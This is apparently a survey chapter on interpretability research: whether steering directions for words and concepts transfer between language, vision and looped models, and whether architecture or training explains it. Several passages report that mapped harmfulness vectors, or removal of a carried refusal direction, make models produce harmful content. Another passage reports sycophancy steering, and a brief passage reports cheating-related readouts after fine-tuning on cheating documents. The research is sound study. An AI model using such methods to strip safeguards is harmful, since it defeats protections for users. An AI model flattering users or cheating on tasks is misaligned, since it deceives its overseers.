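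Dot products determine a set of vectors up to a rotation of the whole set, and the dot products between J-lens vectors also predict the side effects of steering. So if two models had the same predicted side effects for every word and the same relative vector lengths, a rotation would map one set of vectors exactly onto the other, and the reverse is also true. The success of a rotation here is therefore another way of describing how similar the models' predicted side effects are, and in practice they are only roughly similar. For held-out words, the cosines between words in one model correlate at 0.76 with those in another. On the words used for fitting, a similarity score that is 1 for an exact rotation averaged 0.77 in late layers, against 0.40 for shuffled words. Even scrambled data can look partly aligned after a fit in thousands of dimensions, so only held-out words give a fair test.

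### Output rows and hidden states as competitors

Murphy and Brostow trace the idea of fitting a map between two sets of word vectors to machine translation, where Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) linked the word vectors of two languages with a linear map. Others later restricted the map to a rotation. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) used the vocabulary as a common space by rewriting vectors from inside a transformer as scores over its words. One such vector gave high scores to "incompetence", "lame" and "wasting", and its negative did the same for "inspiring", "unforgettable" and "timeless".

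If two models share a vocabulary, these scores can serve as common coordinates. Multiplying a donor vector δ by the donor's output matrix U(A) gives its scores. Its counterpart in the receiver is the vector whose scores under the receiver's output matrix U(B) are closest to those. This method needs no J-lens, but it has the same weakness in the middle layers as the logit lens.

Murphy and Brostow tested a version of this idea with an output-row baseline. They fitted a linear map between the two models' output rows and compared the carried row with the receiver's own row. The correlation was 0.68 at both depths, so a good part of the transfer is available without any Jacobian. The baseline is weaker earlier in the network. In a separate sweep over 20 directed pairs of models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, it fell to between 0.44 and 0.48 at 20 to 33% depth, while J-lens vectors under the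 same kind of map stayed at 0.85 to 0.86. The rows are the same at every depth, so the drop must come from how the receiver's early layers respond to them. Correcting for the later layers matters most at the depths where output rows also steer worst within a single model.

A word's average hidden state, which Murphy and Brostow also used in their kernel comparison, requires no derivatives or output matrix. When carried between language models, these averages reached correlations of 0.81 with a rotation and 0.89 with the linear map, as good as the J-lens vectors or better. This weighs against the view that J-lens directions are what models have in common. A simpler reading is that the models arrange concepts similarly, and that the directions that promote words inherit much of this arrangement. Each correlation probably compares a carried vector with the receiving model's own vector of the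 same kind, so it measures how accurate the map is, not which kind of vector steers better.

Carrying a J-lens vector through a map fitted on hidden states, however, would answer a different question. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026, full title *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*) moves the two uses of a direction with different maps. To steer model B, it sends A's direction through the map from A to B. To read B's states, it uses the map from B to A, transposed, because

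w · (M h(B)) = (Mᵀw) · h(B)

where w is a direction for reading A's states, h(B) is a state in B and M maps B's states to A's.

Moving A's J-lens vector for "puppy", (0.8, 0.6), into the stretched copy C as a push gives (0.8, 1.8), which has the same effects in C as the original had in A: "puppy" gains 1, "dog" gains 0.8 and "car" loses 0.6. Moving it as a reading direction gives (0.8, 0.2), which is C's own J-lens vector but has different effects as a push. If C were a pure rotation of A, both methods would give the same vector. Murphy and Brostow fit their maps on J-lens vectors and score them against the receiver's own, so their test rewards finding the receiver's version of a word direction. It doesn't check whether the moved vector has the same effects in the receiver as the original had in the donor.

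### Directions for behaviors and what the map has seen

Most other work on transfer moves directions for behaviors or broad concepts, such as refusing a request. These directions come from differences between average hidden states. Researchers fit the map between the two models on their hidden states for the same texts, and the choice of texts matters a great deal.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, transferred vectors for eleven concepts, including harmfulness, happiness and sycophancy, between chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used ordinary least squares to fit the map between models. Without steering, Llama 2 gave harmful output on none of the test prompts. Its own harmfulness vector raised the rate to 96%, as did the harmfulness vectors mapped from each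 of the other two models.

This near-perfect match may partly result from how the map was fitted. In the main test, the team fitted it on the same pairs of texts that defined the concept vector. If there are fewer texts than entries in the donor's hidden states, a least-squares map can reproduce the receiver's state for every text exactly. The map then turns the donor's average difference into the receiver's average difference, which is the receiver's own concept vector. Fitting the map on texts about one concept and using it to transfer another is a fairer test, and Huang and colleagues report that this also worked.

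Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, systematically varied the fitting texts. They used 11 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, or 110 directed pairs. The directions were again for behaviors: refusing requests, telling correct answers from wrong ones, and judging sentiment. The table gives the carried direction's effect as a percentage of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. A negative number means that the model picked correct answers less often with the carried direction than without it.

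| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal | Answers, ARC (science questions) | Answers, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus unlabeled prompts of the kind that the direction concerns | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| School math problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| Ordinary questions, but a random donor direction | 0% | −149% | −3% |

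For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to raise the figure from 54% to 102%. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a score for how well the fitting texts cover the direction. Ridge regression shrinks whatever its data don't pin down. If the donor's states for the fitting texts have a total squared variation s along some axis, the map keeps only the fraction s/(s + λ) of a vector's component along it. The coverage score c is the share of the direction's length that survives this shrinking. If the two models correspond linearly on the texts in question, the angle θ between the carried direction and the receiver's own obeys

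sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. Ordinary questions covered the refusal direction with c = 0.88, which allows an error of 28 degrees even when κ is 1. The added prompts raised c to 0.995, which reduces this to 6 degrees. Refusal directions with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

Coverage also helps explain the results for words. The 6,000 fitting words span much of the space that other common words use, so a held-out word's direction rarely falls outside what the map was fitted on, but a behavior's direction can. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on hidden states for single words and used it to transfer vectors for seven personality traits between four instruction-tuned models. The transferred vectors moved every testable trait in the right direction, with 57% of the effect of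 the receiving model's own vector. This is close to the 54% for refusal with ordinary questions, though the two studies measure different things.

The pattern recurs in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) built vectors for six emotions from average hidden states, so these are also concept directions, not word directions. Before alignment, the vectors of Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL for the same emotion had a cosine near zero. A rotation fitted on five emotions and tested on the sixth raised it to 0.31 on average. For vectors built from photographs of faces, maps fitted without any emotion vectors gave 0.47 when fitted on generic photographs and 0.70 when fitted on neutral faces. Xing and colleagues also report that the mapped vectors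 steered the receiving model.

Vectors for rare subject matter seem to transfer poorly, even between models from the same family. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors that control the output language from Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 2B. On a Bulgarian test, the 2B model's own vector succeeded 31% of the time and the imported one 1%. For Czech, the figures were 42% and 2%. Vectors for languages that are more common in web text transferred better.

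Small models' trouble with imported vectors may come less from their size than from the map's coverage. Armstrong and colleagues describe a study by Agarwal (2026), also on concept directions, which found that steering across architectures works for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that. But with the extra prompts in the map, the two smallest receivers that Armstrong and colleagues used, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102% of their own refusal effect. A direction from Llama 3.2 1B also worked as well in Llama 3.1 70B as the large model's own. The two studies used different concepts, though, and refusal may be an easy case. Armstrong and colleagues also note that the receiver's own refusal direction, built directly from 16 prompts of each kind, already recovers 97%. Transferring the refusal vector therefore saves no work,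 but it is useful as evidence that the two models correspond.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a crosscoder instead of fitting a single matrix. A crosscoder is a network trained to describe two models' hidden states with one dictionary of features, where each shared feature has a vector in both models. To translate a sycophancy vector from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3-8B, they found the shared features whose Llama vectors had the highest cosine similarity to it, then averaged the matching Qwen vectors, weighted by those similarities. When steered with the translated vector, Qwen flattered users much as Llama had. The evidence is sample replies rather than success rates, so it shows that such a translation can work but not how often.

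In the same work, some features did not transfer reliably. The crosscoder reserved some features for one model alone, including one in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The researchers moved features between models with a fitted linear map, steered both models and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the resulting behavior was. The reserved features often behaved differently after the move, while the shared ones usually behaved alike. Average similarity over common words or behaviors can be high despite these differences.

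Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, moved a whole hidden state instead of a direction. He trained a small nonlinear network to convert a donor model's state for a question into the receiver's. In three pairs of models, the network picked out the right question from 20 candidates 45 to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. He then replaced one state in the receiver's middle layer with the converted state, let the receiver write freely, and checked whether the text resembled the original question more than the other 19.

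This worked in 7 of 30 trials when Qwen2-0.5B supplied the state for Phi-3-mini, and in none of 30 for either pair in which Mistral 7B received the state. So a map can match states well and still have no measurable effect on behavior. But replacing a state removes everything else it held, the test covers ten questions, and the positive result barely reaches statistical significance. The test provides little evidence about the effect of adding a word's vector and leaving the rest of the state in place.

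### Shared label words can pass for shared reasoning

When two models have to answer with the same words, a direction can also transfer between them at a high rate without a shared concept. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, gave models a fact such as "Alice is married to Bob" and asked whether a second sentence, such as "Alice is married to Alice", follows from it or contradicts it. Llama 3.2 1B answered "entailment" every time, so it was nearly perfect on one kind of question and wrong on every contradiction.

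The researchers took the difference between average hidden states in successful and failed cases and added it at layer 13 of 16. This corrected all the contradictions, but by pushing the model toward the word "contradiction" rather than repairing its logic. When they applied the vector to questions the model already answered correctly, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model wrote "contradiction" on 298 of 500 entailments. Adding a constant bonus to the label tokens produced the same results on the tasks they compared. Adding the vector only where the model writes the label had the full effect, and adding it only during the written reasoning had none.

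Yuan and Vlachos fitted a linear map on 1,000 pairs of late-layer states and used it to move the Llama vector into Qwen 3.5 9B, which raised Qwen's accuracy on their test from 6.2% to 96.6%. A map fitted on unrelated Wikipedia text raised it to 95.2%, and a random map had no effect. We would expect these results if late layers in both models contain a direction for each label word and the map lines these directions up. The results are not evidence that the models share a way of detecting contradictions.

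In a second control, the researchers assigned the labels "success" and "failure" at random before taking the difference. The resulting vector still turned every answer into "contradiction", for a nominal score of 100%. They attribute this to success and failure coinciding with the two label words in their data. Random assignment should break that link, though, so the rescaling is a likelier reason. The two shuffled averages differ only by noise, but the method stretches any difference to a fixed length, and in late layers the states may vary mostly along the axis between the two labels. Either way, the effect came from the label axis, since vectors of the same length in random directions had no effect.

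Yuan and Vlachos write that weak pushes fail to correct the contradictions, but they report perfect accuracy at a sixth of the chosen strength in their sweep. The bonus on label tokens and the position test support the main conclusion independently of the sweep.

Pushing toward a word is the intended effect of a word direction, so the warning is about what a successful transfer shows. When a rotated vector makes its word rank first at 87% depth, the result is close to what shared label directions alone would produce. The side effects at 53% depth and the J-lens vectors' advantage over output rows in earlier layers are better evidence, because neither follows just from two models having a late direction for the same word.

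The refusal results are also hard to explain by label words alone. Armstrong and colleagues removed the carried refusal direction from the receiver and had a separate safety classifier judge the replies to harmful requests. The classifier flagged 33 to 54% of them as unsafe, compared with 6 to 8% without the edit and 53% when they removed the receiver's own direction. The edited models wrote harmful content rather than just avoiding phrases such as "I can't".

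The equivalent test for word directions would repeat the spider experiment with a vector from another model. It would move the difference between "ant" and "spider" from one model into a second and check whether the second model's answer changes from 8 to 6. Murphy and Brostow's tests between language models measure only word scores after steering, so they don't show whether a transferred direction can take part in the receiving model's reasoning.

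## Architecture or training: what evidence tells them apart

A word's direction taken from one language model can keep much of its effect in another. But nearly all the models tested are transformers trained on overlapping text, so either their architecture or their training could explain why their word directions match.

### Three explanations and what they predict

According to the architectural explanation, language models have usable word directions because they all have an output matrix and skip connections, through which each layer adds to the hidden state. If these two features are enough, any network that has them will have usable word directions, whatever it learned in training.

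According to the prediction explanation, networks develop similar structure because of the task they learn. A network that learns to predict words, or to sort inputs into named classes, must learn how those words or classes relate to each other. Networks that do this well may arrange them similarly even if their designs and data differ.

The single-model explanation is that the directions depend on one model's data, tokenizer, or post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

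The table lists what each explanation predicts. "Agreement" means two models have similarly arranged word directions, so steering toward "dog" makes much the same other words more likely in both.

| Test | Wiring | Prediction | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | As much agreement as with trained layers | Much less agreement | Much less agreement |
| Same design and data, new random seed | Agreement | Agreement | Agreement, since the data are the same |
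| Checkpoints during pretraining | Present from the start | Appears in every model as its predictions improve | Timing depends on the data |
| Base model against its chat version | No difference | Already in the base model | New or rearranged directions in the chat version |
| New architecture, same data | Less agreement | Agreement | Agreement |
| Same architecture, new data | Agreement | Agreement, if the data describe the same world | Little agreement |
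| No named output during training | Agreement once someone attaches an output matrix | Little agreement | Little agreement |

Steering toward a word, arranging the words in a certain way and reasoning with them are separate effects, and architecture may explain some of them while training explains others.

### What the wiring guarantees

The basic steering effect doesn't require training, because a small push along a word's J-lens vector raises that word's average score by construction in any network where the vector isn't zero. For example, in an untrained network with skip connections, the average Jacobian is close to the identity matrix, so the J-lens vector for "dog" is close to the dog row of the output matrix.

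Pushing an untrained network toward "dog", however, would raise "puppy" no more than "carburetor", because its output rows are still random. Two random rows with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

A symmetry argument shows that a transformer's architecture can't be what places related words near each other. The model receives each token as a number, and the architecture treats all the numbers alike. If we swap the numbers for "puppy" and "carburetor" throughout the training text, and swap the matching rows of the starting weights, training proceeds exactly as before and produces the same model with those two rows swapped. So if "dog" lies near "puppy" in two different models, that must come from what they learned.

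In the main test of the wiring explanation, Murphy and Brostow gave every layer of ten trained language models new random weights but kept the trained embedding matrix, output matrix and final normalization. The late-layer J-lens vectors still had a CKA of 0.57 across model families, compared with 0.78 for the original trained models.

The 0.57 reflects both the rows of the output matrix, which are learned in training, and wiring that preserves them. The test mostly compares slightly blurred copies of those rows, and the rows score 0.64 on their own, so the result doesn't show that the wiring accounts for most of the agreement. By the symmetry argument, a network whose output matrix is also random should score near zero.

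The gap between 0.57 and 0.78 counts against the wiring explanation more directly, because the wiring is the same in both cases. The gap is wider for the covariance-weighted kernels, which scored 0.91 with trained layers but 0.54 when Murphy and Brostow kept the trained states and computed the Jacobians from random layers. CKA scores aren't additive, so we can't use these numbers to calculate what share of the agreement comes from the layers.

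### Word counts and shared predictions

Training could produce agreement in a fairly dull way. "Dog" and "puppy" often appear together in any large body of English, and two models might match only because both absorbed these counts. A standard measure is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(s, t) = log [ P(s, t) / (P(s) P(t)) ]

where P(s, t) is the probability that words s and t appear near each other, and P(s) and P(t) are their separate probabilities. Murphy and Brostow computed a version of it that sets negative values to zero, using 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They also took GloVe vectors, which are fixed word vectors that other researchers had built from co-occurrence counts. After they removed the part of each model's kernel that these two sources could predict, the late-layer CKA was still 0.72.

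Simple pair counts therefore explain little of the agreement. Shared training text might still explain the rest, because language models learn from whole passages and the removal took out only the linear effects of pairwise statistics.

The prediction explanation also has some theoretical support. Suppose that two models of the same width give the same next-token probabilities for every text x. Their logits can then differ only by a constant, so for any two words s and t

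(u_A(s) − u_A(t)) · g_A(x) = (u_B(s) − u_B(t)) · g_B(x)

where g_A(x) and g_B(x) are the two models' normalized last states. If we stack d such word differences into matrices D_A and D_B, and D_A has an inverse, then

g_A(x) = D_A⁻¹ D_B g_B(x)

One fixed matrix converts each final hidden state of model B into the corresponding state of model A. The models could have quite different layers, because the argument depends only on their predictions.

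Murphy and Brostow cite results of this kind, which guarantee a linear map but not a rotation. Real models' predictions are also only similar, not identical, and the argument covers only the last layer. They conjecture that a rotation does nearly as well as a general linear map because models that learn from different views of one world may recover the same relations among concepts. This is a version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and they leave testing it to future work.

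### Text directions in models that see images

Vision models help separate the effects of training on text from those of training on prediction in general. Murphy and Brostow first used two models whose training paired images with text. They subtracted Llama 3.1 8B's J-lens vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant" and rotated the result into the hidden space of Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images. When they added the rotated vector to the parts of the hidden state that represent a photo of a dog, the model reported an elephant.

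Across 24 pairs of objects, Qwen3-VL named the new object in 87% of tests with vectors from four source language models, compared with 99% with its own vector. When the image showed two dogs side by side and the vector was added to one half, the answer changed for that half alone in 92% of tests. The steered model also answered questions about the object's properties, such as whether it had legs or wheels. When the right answers for the old and new objects differed, it answered as it would for a real image of the new object 74% of the time, compared with 6% without steering.

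In SDXL, an image generator, the rotated vectors changed the drawn object in 55% of images, compared with 89% for SDXL's own vector. But rotated GloVe vectors reached 51% in Qwen3-VL and 43% in SDXL, so word co-occurrence alone can produce much of the effect in both models. Both models could also have learned much of their arrangement of words from the captions they were trained on.

Image classifiers avoid this problem. Murphy and Brostow's kernel comparison includes 19 vision transformers trained to sort photos into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with only class numbers as labels. Each has an output matrix with one row per class, so each class has a J-lens vector, as each word does in a language model. The researchers matched class names with words, then fitted a rotation on almost 600 of these pairs and tested it on 120 others. They left close relatives of the test classes out of the fitting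 set.

All 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model worked to some extent in both directions, as measured by the rise in the target's logit minus the average rise in the other classes' logits.

| Direction | Rotated vector | Best linear map | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model to classifier | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Classifier to language model | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

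The rotated vectors therefore had 23% and 20% of the effect of the receiver's own. The gap is larger in terms of odds, because logits are on a logarithmic scale. A rise of 3.1 multiplies the odds by about 20, and a rise of 13.5 multiplies them by about 730,000. Two thirds of the rise was also shared with related classes, so steering toward one dog breed mostly favored dogs in general.

Still, the exchange rules out the claim that matching directions require text or a shared tokenizer, since the classifiers had neither. Architecture alone isn't enough either, because randomizing the classifiers' layers cut the steering effect by a factor of 3.5. The result fits the prediction explanation best, but people chose the 1,000 classes from WordNet, a dictionary of word relations. The classifiers therefore learned categories drawn by English speakers, even though they saw no words.

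Murphy and Brostow found stronger agreement among video classifiers that had learned the same 400 human actions. One of these, R(2+1)D-18, is a convolutional model without attention or layer normalization. It agreed with five families of video transformers at least as well as they agreed with one another, so this kind of agreement doesn't require attention. Vectors rotated from one model into another made the intended action the receiving model's top prediction on an average of 48 to 68% of clips, depending on the group of models, compared with at most 0.2% for rotations fitted on shuffled actions. However, R(2+1)D-18 has skip connections and a linear output, as the transformers do, and it learned from the same clips, so the agreement could still come from these shared parts of the architecture or from the shared training data.

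### Networks that never learned names

Murphy and Brostow took 14 self-supervised vision models from the DINOv2 and DINOv3 families, left their weights unchanged and trained a linear classifier on top of each. The resulting networks have skip connections and an output matrix, but their layers were trained on images without labels.

Agreement between these networks and the 23 language models was measured by counting shared nearest neighbors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The hidden states scored 0.215, close to the ImageNet classifiers' 0.227, but the J-lens vectors scored only 0.140, against 0.245 for the classifiers. With random layers and a newly trained output matrix, the score was 0.174, so the trained layers made the agreement worse. Larger models also scored lower.

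This is the clearest evidence against architecture alone, because the ingredients are all present and the layers still add nothing. A network can arrange images much as a language model arranges words without ever learning names, but it apparently needs training on named outputs before its layers push toward them in a similar way.

V-JEPA 2 complicates this account. Meta trained its encoder to predict hidden parts of videos, again without labels, then froze it and trained a classifier on top (four attention layers and a linear layer) to recognize 174 actions. The encoder's J-lens vectors agreed with those of supervised video models as strongly as the supervised models' vectors agreed with each other, and re-initializing the encoder's layers sharply reduced this agreement.

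So the layer that an experimenter steers need not have been trained with labels. The difference may arise because V-JEPA 2's classifier can transform the encoder's features, while DINO's linear classifier can only weight them. The comparisons also differ, because Murphy and Brostow compared V-JEPA 2 with models that had learned the same actions, and the DINO models with language models.

A third group of models, CLIP and SigLIP2, also shows that a learned output can produce agreement that looks like the result of training the whole network. These models train an image network and a text network together, and the text network's vector for a word serves as its output row. When read through a trained text network, image networks with random weights agreed with one another at 0.40 to 0.77, about the same as trained image networks (0.41 to 0.64). Once Murphy and Brostow removed the text network's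 contribution, the CLIP image networks agreed with language models at only 0.07 to 0.13, and the SigLIP2 ones at 0.02 to 0.03.

### Transformers that reuse their layers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, which adds depth without adding weights. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) repeated the Claude experiments on two such models and used Qwen 3.6 27B, a standard transformer, for comparison.

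Ouro has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times. Its developers trained the state at the end of every loop to predict the next word. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and runs a core of four layers a variable number of times, which was 16 in these tests. It mixes the encoded input back in at each repetition, and its developers applied the training loss only to the final output.

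The first lens treated each model as one very deep transformer and used the average Jacobian to carry states to the last one. On Ouro, it showed little but punctuation in the first three loops, even though the missing concepts were present. For "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", Wang and Reid confirmed that both the second and the third loop represented "Italy". But when they used the average Jacobian to carry a state from one loop to the next, "Italy" disappeared.

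They trace this to the end of the loop, where training makes Ouro turn its state into something close to a next-word prediction, so the next loop has to build its own representation again. A single average matrix can't capture this change of format. In Huginn, the average fails for a different reason. The effects of a state on later repetitions vary so much between texts that they cancel in the average after about two repetitions, as the theory of Ostrow and colleagues predicts for effects with low context coherence.

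Wang and Reid therefore fitted several lenses, each aimed at the end of a nearby loop or repetition. With these lenses, "Italy" appeared in Ouro from the second loop onward. The lenses also gave usable steering vectors, but the results varied a great deal by model.

| Test | Qwen 3.6 27B | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the item the model is about to name: target in top 5 | 69% | 80% | 98% |
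| Two-hop swap: answer fits the replacement | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Two-hop questions answered correctly without an edit | 63% | 48% | 28% |
| One swap applied to many questions | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Name an injected concept as the top answer | 0% | 31% | 0% |

Huginn was the easiest model to push toward a different word but the hardest to steer through an intermediate step that it doesn't write out, so these kinds of effect need separate explanations. Its low score on the unedited questions suggests that it often had no such step to edit.

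Where edits worked best also depended on the design. In Ouro, a swap worked 38% of the time if Wang and Reid held it in place during loops two to four, but only 21 to 29% of the time if they made it in a single loop. After a swap in the second loop alone, the later loops often recomputed the original answer from the text. In Huginn, editing only the last stretch of repetitions had the same effect as editing every stretch they tried, while editing only the stretch before it worked 3% of the time.

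Word directions therefore persist despite a substantial change in architecture, which favors the prediction explanation. The differences between the models are harder to attribute to either architecture or training. Of the three models, only Ouro could name an injected concept, and Wang and Reid link this to its training at the end of every loop. This is a feature of training rather than architecture, and the other two models lack it. Wang and Reid acknowledge that, with one model per design, they cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of training recipe and size.

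Two of Wang and Reid's results are more directly attributable to architecture. Lenses fitted separately for different repetitions of Huginn's core had a cosine of 0.9991 when compared at the same distance from their targets, as expected of layers that share weights. Huginn also mixes its input back in as it repeats the core. When Wang and Reid replaced that input with another prompt's, starting partway through the repetitions, the model switched to the other prompt's answer in all 30 runs. The weights were the same throughout, so differences in training can't explain the switch.

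### Other changes to the architecture

In a small experiment, Murphy and Brostow trained a small vision transformer on the same data, ImageNet, twice with layer normalization and twice with a simple elementwise function in its place. If normalization were the reason that a rotation transfers directions almost as well as a general linear map, the rotation should transfer them less well without it.

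The rotation's share of the linear map's effect rose by 0.10 from language model to classifier, and by 0.03, within the margin of error, from classifier to language model. But the replacement function also restricts how a model can re-express its coordinates. Apart from changes of scale, it too allows only rotations and reflections, so the experiment can't show whether such restrictions matter.

Mamba models are state-space models, which are further from the standard design. Each layer updates a running memory with every new token instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) extends the J-lens to this memory by averaging the slopes of the last hidden state with respect to the memory.

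Information in Mamba can reach a later word through the layer's current output or through later versions of the memory. The full lens includes both routes and a second lens includes only the current output, so the difference between them measures the memory route. Another control scrambles the order of the memory's entries, which should destroy the readout if particular directions matter. Mamba still has skip connections and an output matrix, so experiments on it can test whether attention is necessary, but not the wiring explanation as a whole. All the networks in these experiments have skip connections, and testing one without them would be much more informative.

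### Base models and their post-trained versions

Word directions exist in base models, so post-training did not create them. The models that Murphy and Brostow steered toward single words were all base models, and Gurnee and colleagues report that these directions are present and in use in a Claude base model, before any training on human preferences.

Post-training changes which words become active, and when. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a Claude model and its base version. In one prompt, the user mentions taking Tylenol and says the pain is gone. When the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the post-trained model while the model was still reading the user's sentence. With a standard dose of 1,000 mg, the lens showed "safely" and "safe". In the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

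A similar difference appeared in nine prompts where the user mentions a recent death while asking for practical help. Both models offered sympathy, and by the time they replied, words like "sorry" and "grief" ranked high in both readouts. In the post-trained model, these words tended to appear earlier, during the user's message.

In another test, the models were told to copy a sentence without thinking about a given concept. The concept showed up in the readout of both models in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials in the post-trained model and 17% in the base model, and "damn" appeared in 82% and 30%, respectively. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as a reaction to the failed attempt, but they have not shown that the failure causes the words to appear.

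Fine-tuning on unusual data can also change which words rank high. Gurnee and colleagues compared a baseline with a version fine-tuned on invented documents about cheating on coding tasks. Even before any reinforcement learning, words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked high in the fine-tuned version at the start of replies to 40 ordinary coding requests, and hardly ever did in the baseline. The two models share a design and most of their training, so the added documents are the likely cause.

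All of these are readouts, so they don't show whether an edit would work equally well in both versions. Wang and Reid provide some evidence on edits. They reran their experiments on a version of Ouro that had further training on about 8.3 million reasoning examples, and most results were within a few points of the originals. The model still named an injected concept 31% of the time. One clear exception was a test of whether the language of a passage appears in the readout only when the question requires it. In the reasoning version, it appeared either way.

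Each version of a model has its own Jacobian, which complicates comparisons between versions. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) fits a lens on the base version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, and applies it unchanged to three later stages of post-training. But if post-training changed how the later layers respond, the base model's lens would be inaccurate for the later stages, and the error could look like a change in what the model represents. Refitting the lens at each stage avoids this error, but a change in the readout could then come from the new lens. Running the test both ways would show how much the results depend on this choice.

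The evidence therefore supports only a weak form of the single-model explanation. A model's particular training changes which directions it activates in a given context, but the directions exist before that training.

### When the directions appear, and what remains untested

Much less is known about pretraining. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know how early the structure emerges, or whether it emerges gradually or suddenly. Wang and Reid leave pretraining checkpoints to future work. A published collection contains J-lenses for Olmo 3 7B "across training", but the lenses alone don't show whether steering works at each stage.

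Research on another property of transformers shows how such a test could work. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports negative cosine similarities between neighboring layers, a sign that each layer partly undoes the one before, and tracks this pattern across seven checkpoints from each of three open models. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear in the middle layers by 21% (about half a trillion tokens), and grew stronger from there. The other two models showed the same progression. The architecture stayed constant throughout, so the pattern must come from training, and specifically from pretraining, since it appeared before any post-training. The same reasoning would apply to J-lens vectors.

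A J-lens vector is the product of the average Jacobian and a row of the output matrix, and both change during training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) finds that the output matrix reorganizes during pretraining, and that a model can represent something before its output matrix can express it. An early checkpoint that steers poorly might therefore have a useful hidden state but an immature output matrix. Combining the Jacobian from one checkpoint with the output rows from another could show which of the two accounts for the change in steering.

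Two other comparisons are missing from the language-model studies above. The first is between models that differ only in their random starting weights. Murphy and Brostow cite work that aligned the hidden states of such models with maps close to rotations, but their own comparisons of J-lens vectors use one model of each kind. Without this baseline, we can't tell whether a CKA of 0.78 is high. If two such models scored 0.80, models from different families would agree almost as well as copies of the same model. If the copies scored 0.98, there would be a lot of disagreement left to explain.

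The other missing comparison is between models with tied embeddings, which use one table as both the embedding and output matrix, and models with untied embeddings. In a tied model, skip connections can pass the input vector for "dog" directly to its own output row, which might make word directions easier to use in early layers. Existing tied and untied models also differ in size, data and developer, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of tying.

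### Why 23 models are fewer than 23 cases

Murphy and Brostow's 207 pairs of language models are weaker evidence than 207 independent pairs would be, because they come from only 23 models in five families, and each model appears in about 18 pairs. Murphy and Brostow compute their uncertainty by resampling the models, which accounts for the reuse of each model but not for what models in the same family have in common.

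They have a lot in common. Developers of open models draw on the same public web text and Wikipedia, and they copy successful designs from each other. Suppose that n models share influences that give any two of them a correlation of ρ in the outcome of interest. Their average is then only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. If ρ is 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, 23 models are worth 1.9 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of them would be worth only two. More models of the same kind would make the average look more precise without making it better evidence about new architectures or new data.

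The same applies to the 437 pairings of language models with image classifiers, which involve 42 networks. All 19 classifiers are vision transformers trained on ImageNet photos. But the language models learned from a different kind of data, so agreement between the two groups is less likely to reflect shared training examples. An effect of 20 to 23% across the two groups can therefore be better evidence for the prediction explanation than a much larger effect between two language models.

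We also can't tell from Gemma 3's low scores whether architecture or training caused them, because a single unusual family can differ from the others in data, architecture and training procedure at once.

### The experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive test would train new models and change one factor at a time. The first set of models would share the same text, tokenizer and order of examples but differ in architecture. It could include a standard transformer, a looped transformer, a Mamba model and, if one can be trained well, a network without skip connections. The second set would share an architecture and tokenizer but train on corpora that don't overlap, some of which should differ in subject and source, such as fiction, news and scientific writing. A separate comparison would then change the tokenizer.

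Each combination of architecture and corpus needs at least three seeds. At that minimum, training four architectures on one corpus, and one of those architectures on three more corpora, would take 21 models. Training all four architectures on all four corpora would take 48 models, and would also show whether some architectures depend on their data more than others. Agreement between existing models levels off above roughly 1 billion parameters, so models of that size might be enough to compare arrangements of words. Reasoning tests such as the two-hop swap may need larger models.

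Agreement between models that share an architecture and corpus but differ in random seed is the highest we should expect when either one changes. Suppose it is 0.95. If a new architecture lowers agreement to 0.93 and a new corpus lowers it to 0.60, the training data accounts for most of the difference, as the single-model explanation predicts. If the reverse happens, architecture matters more than the current evidence suggests. If agreement stays near 0.95 in both cases, the prediction explanation gains the most support.

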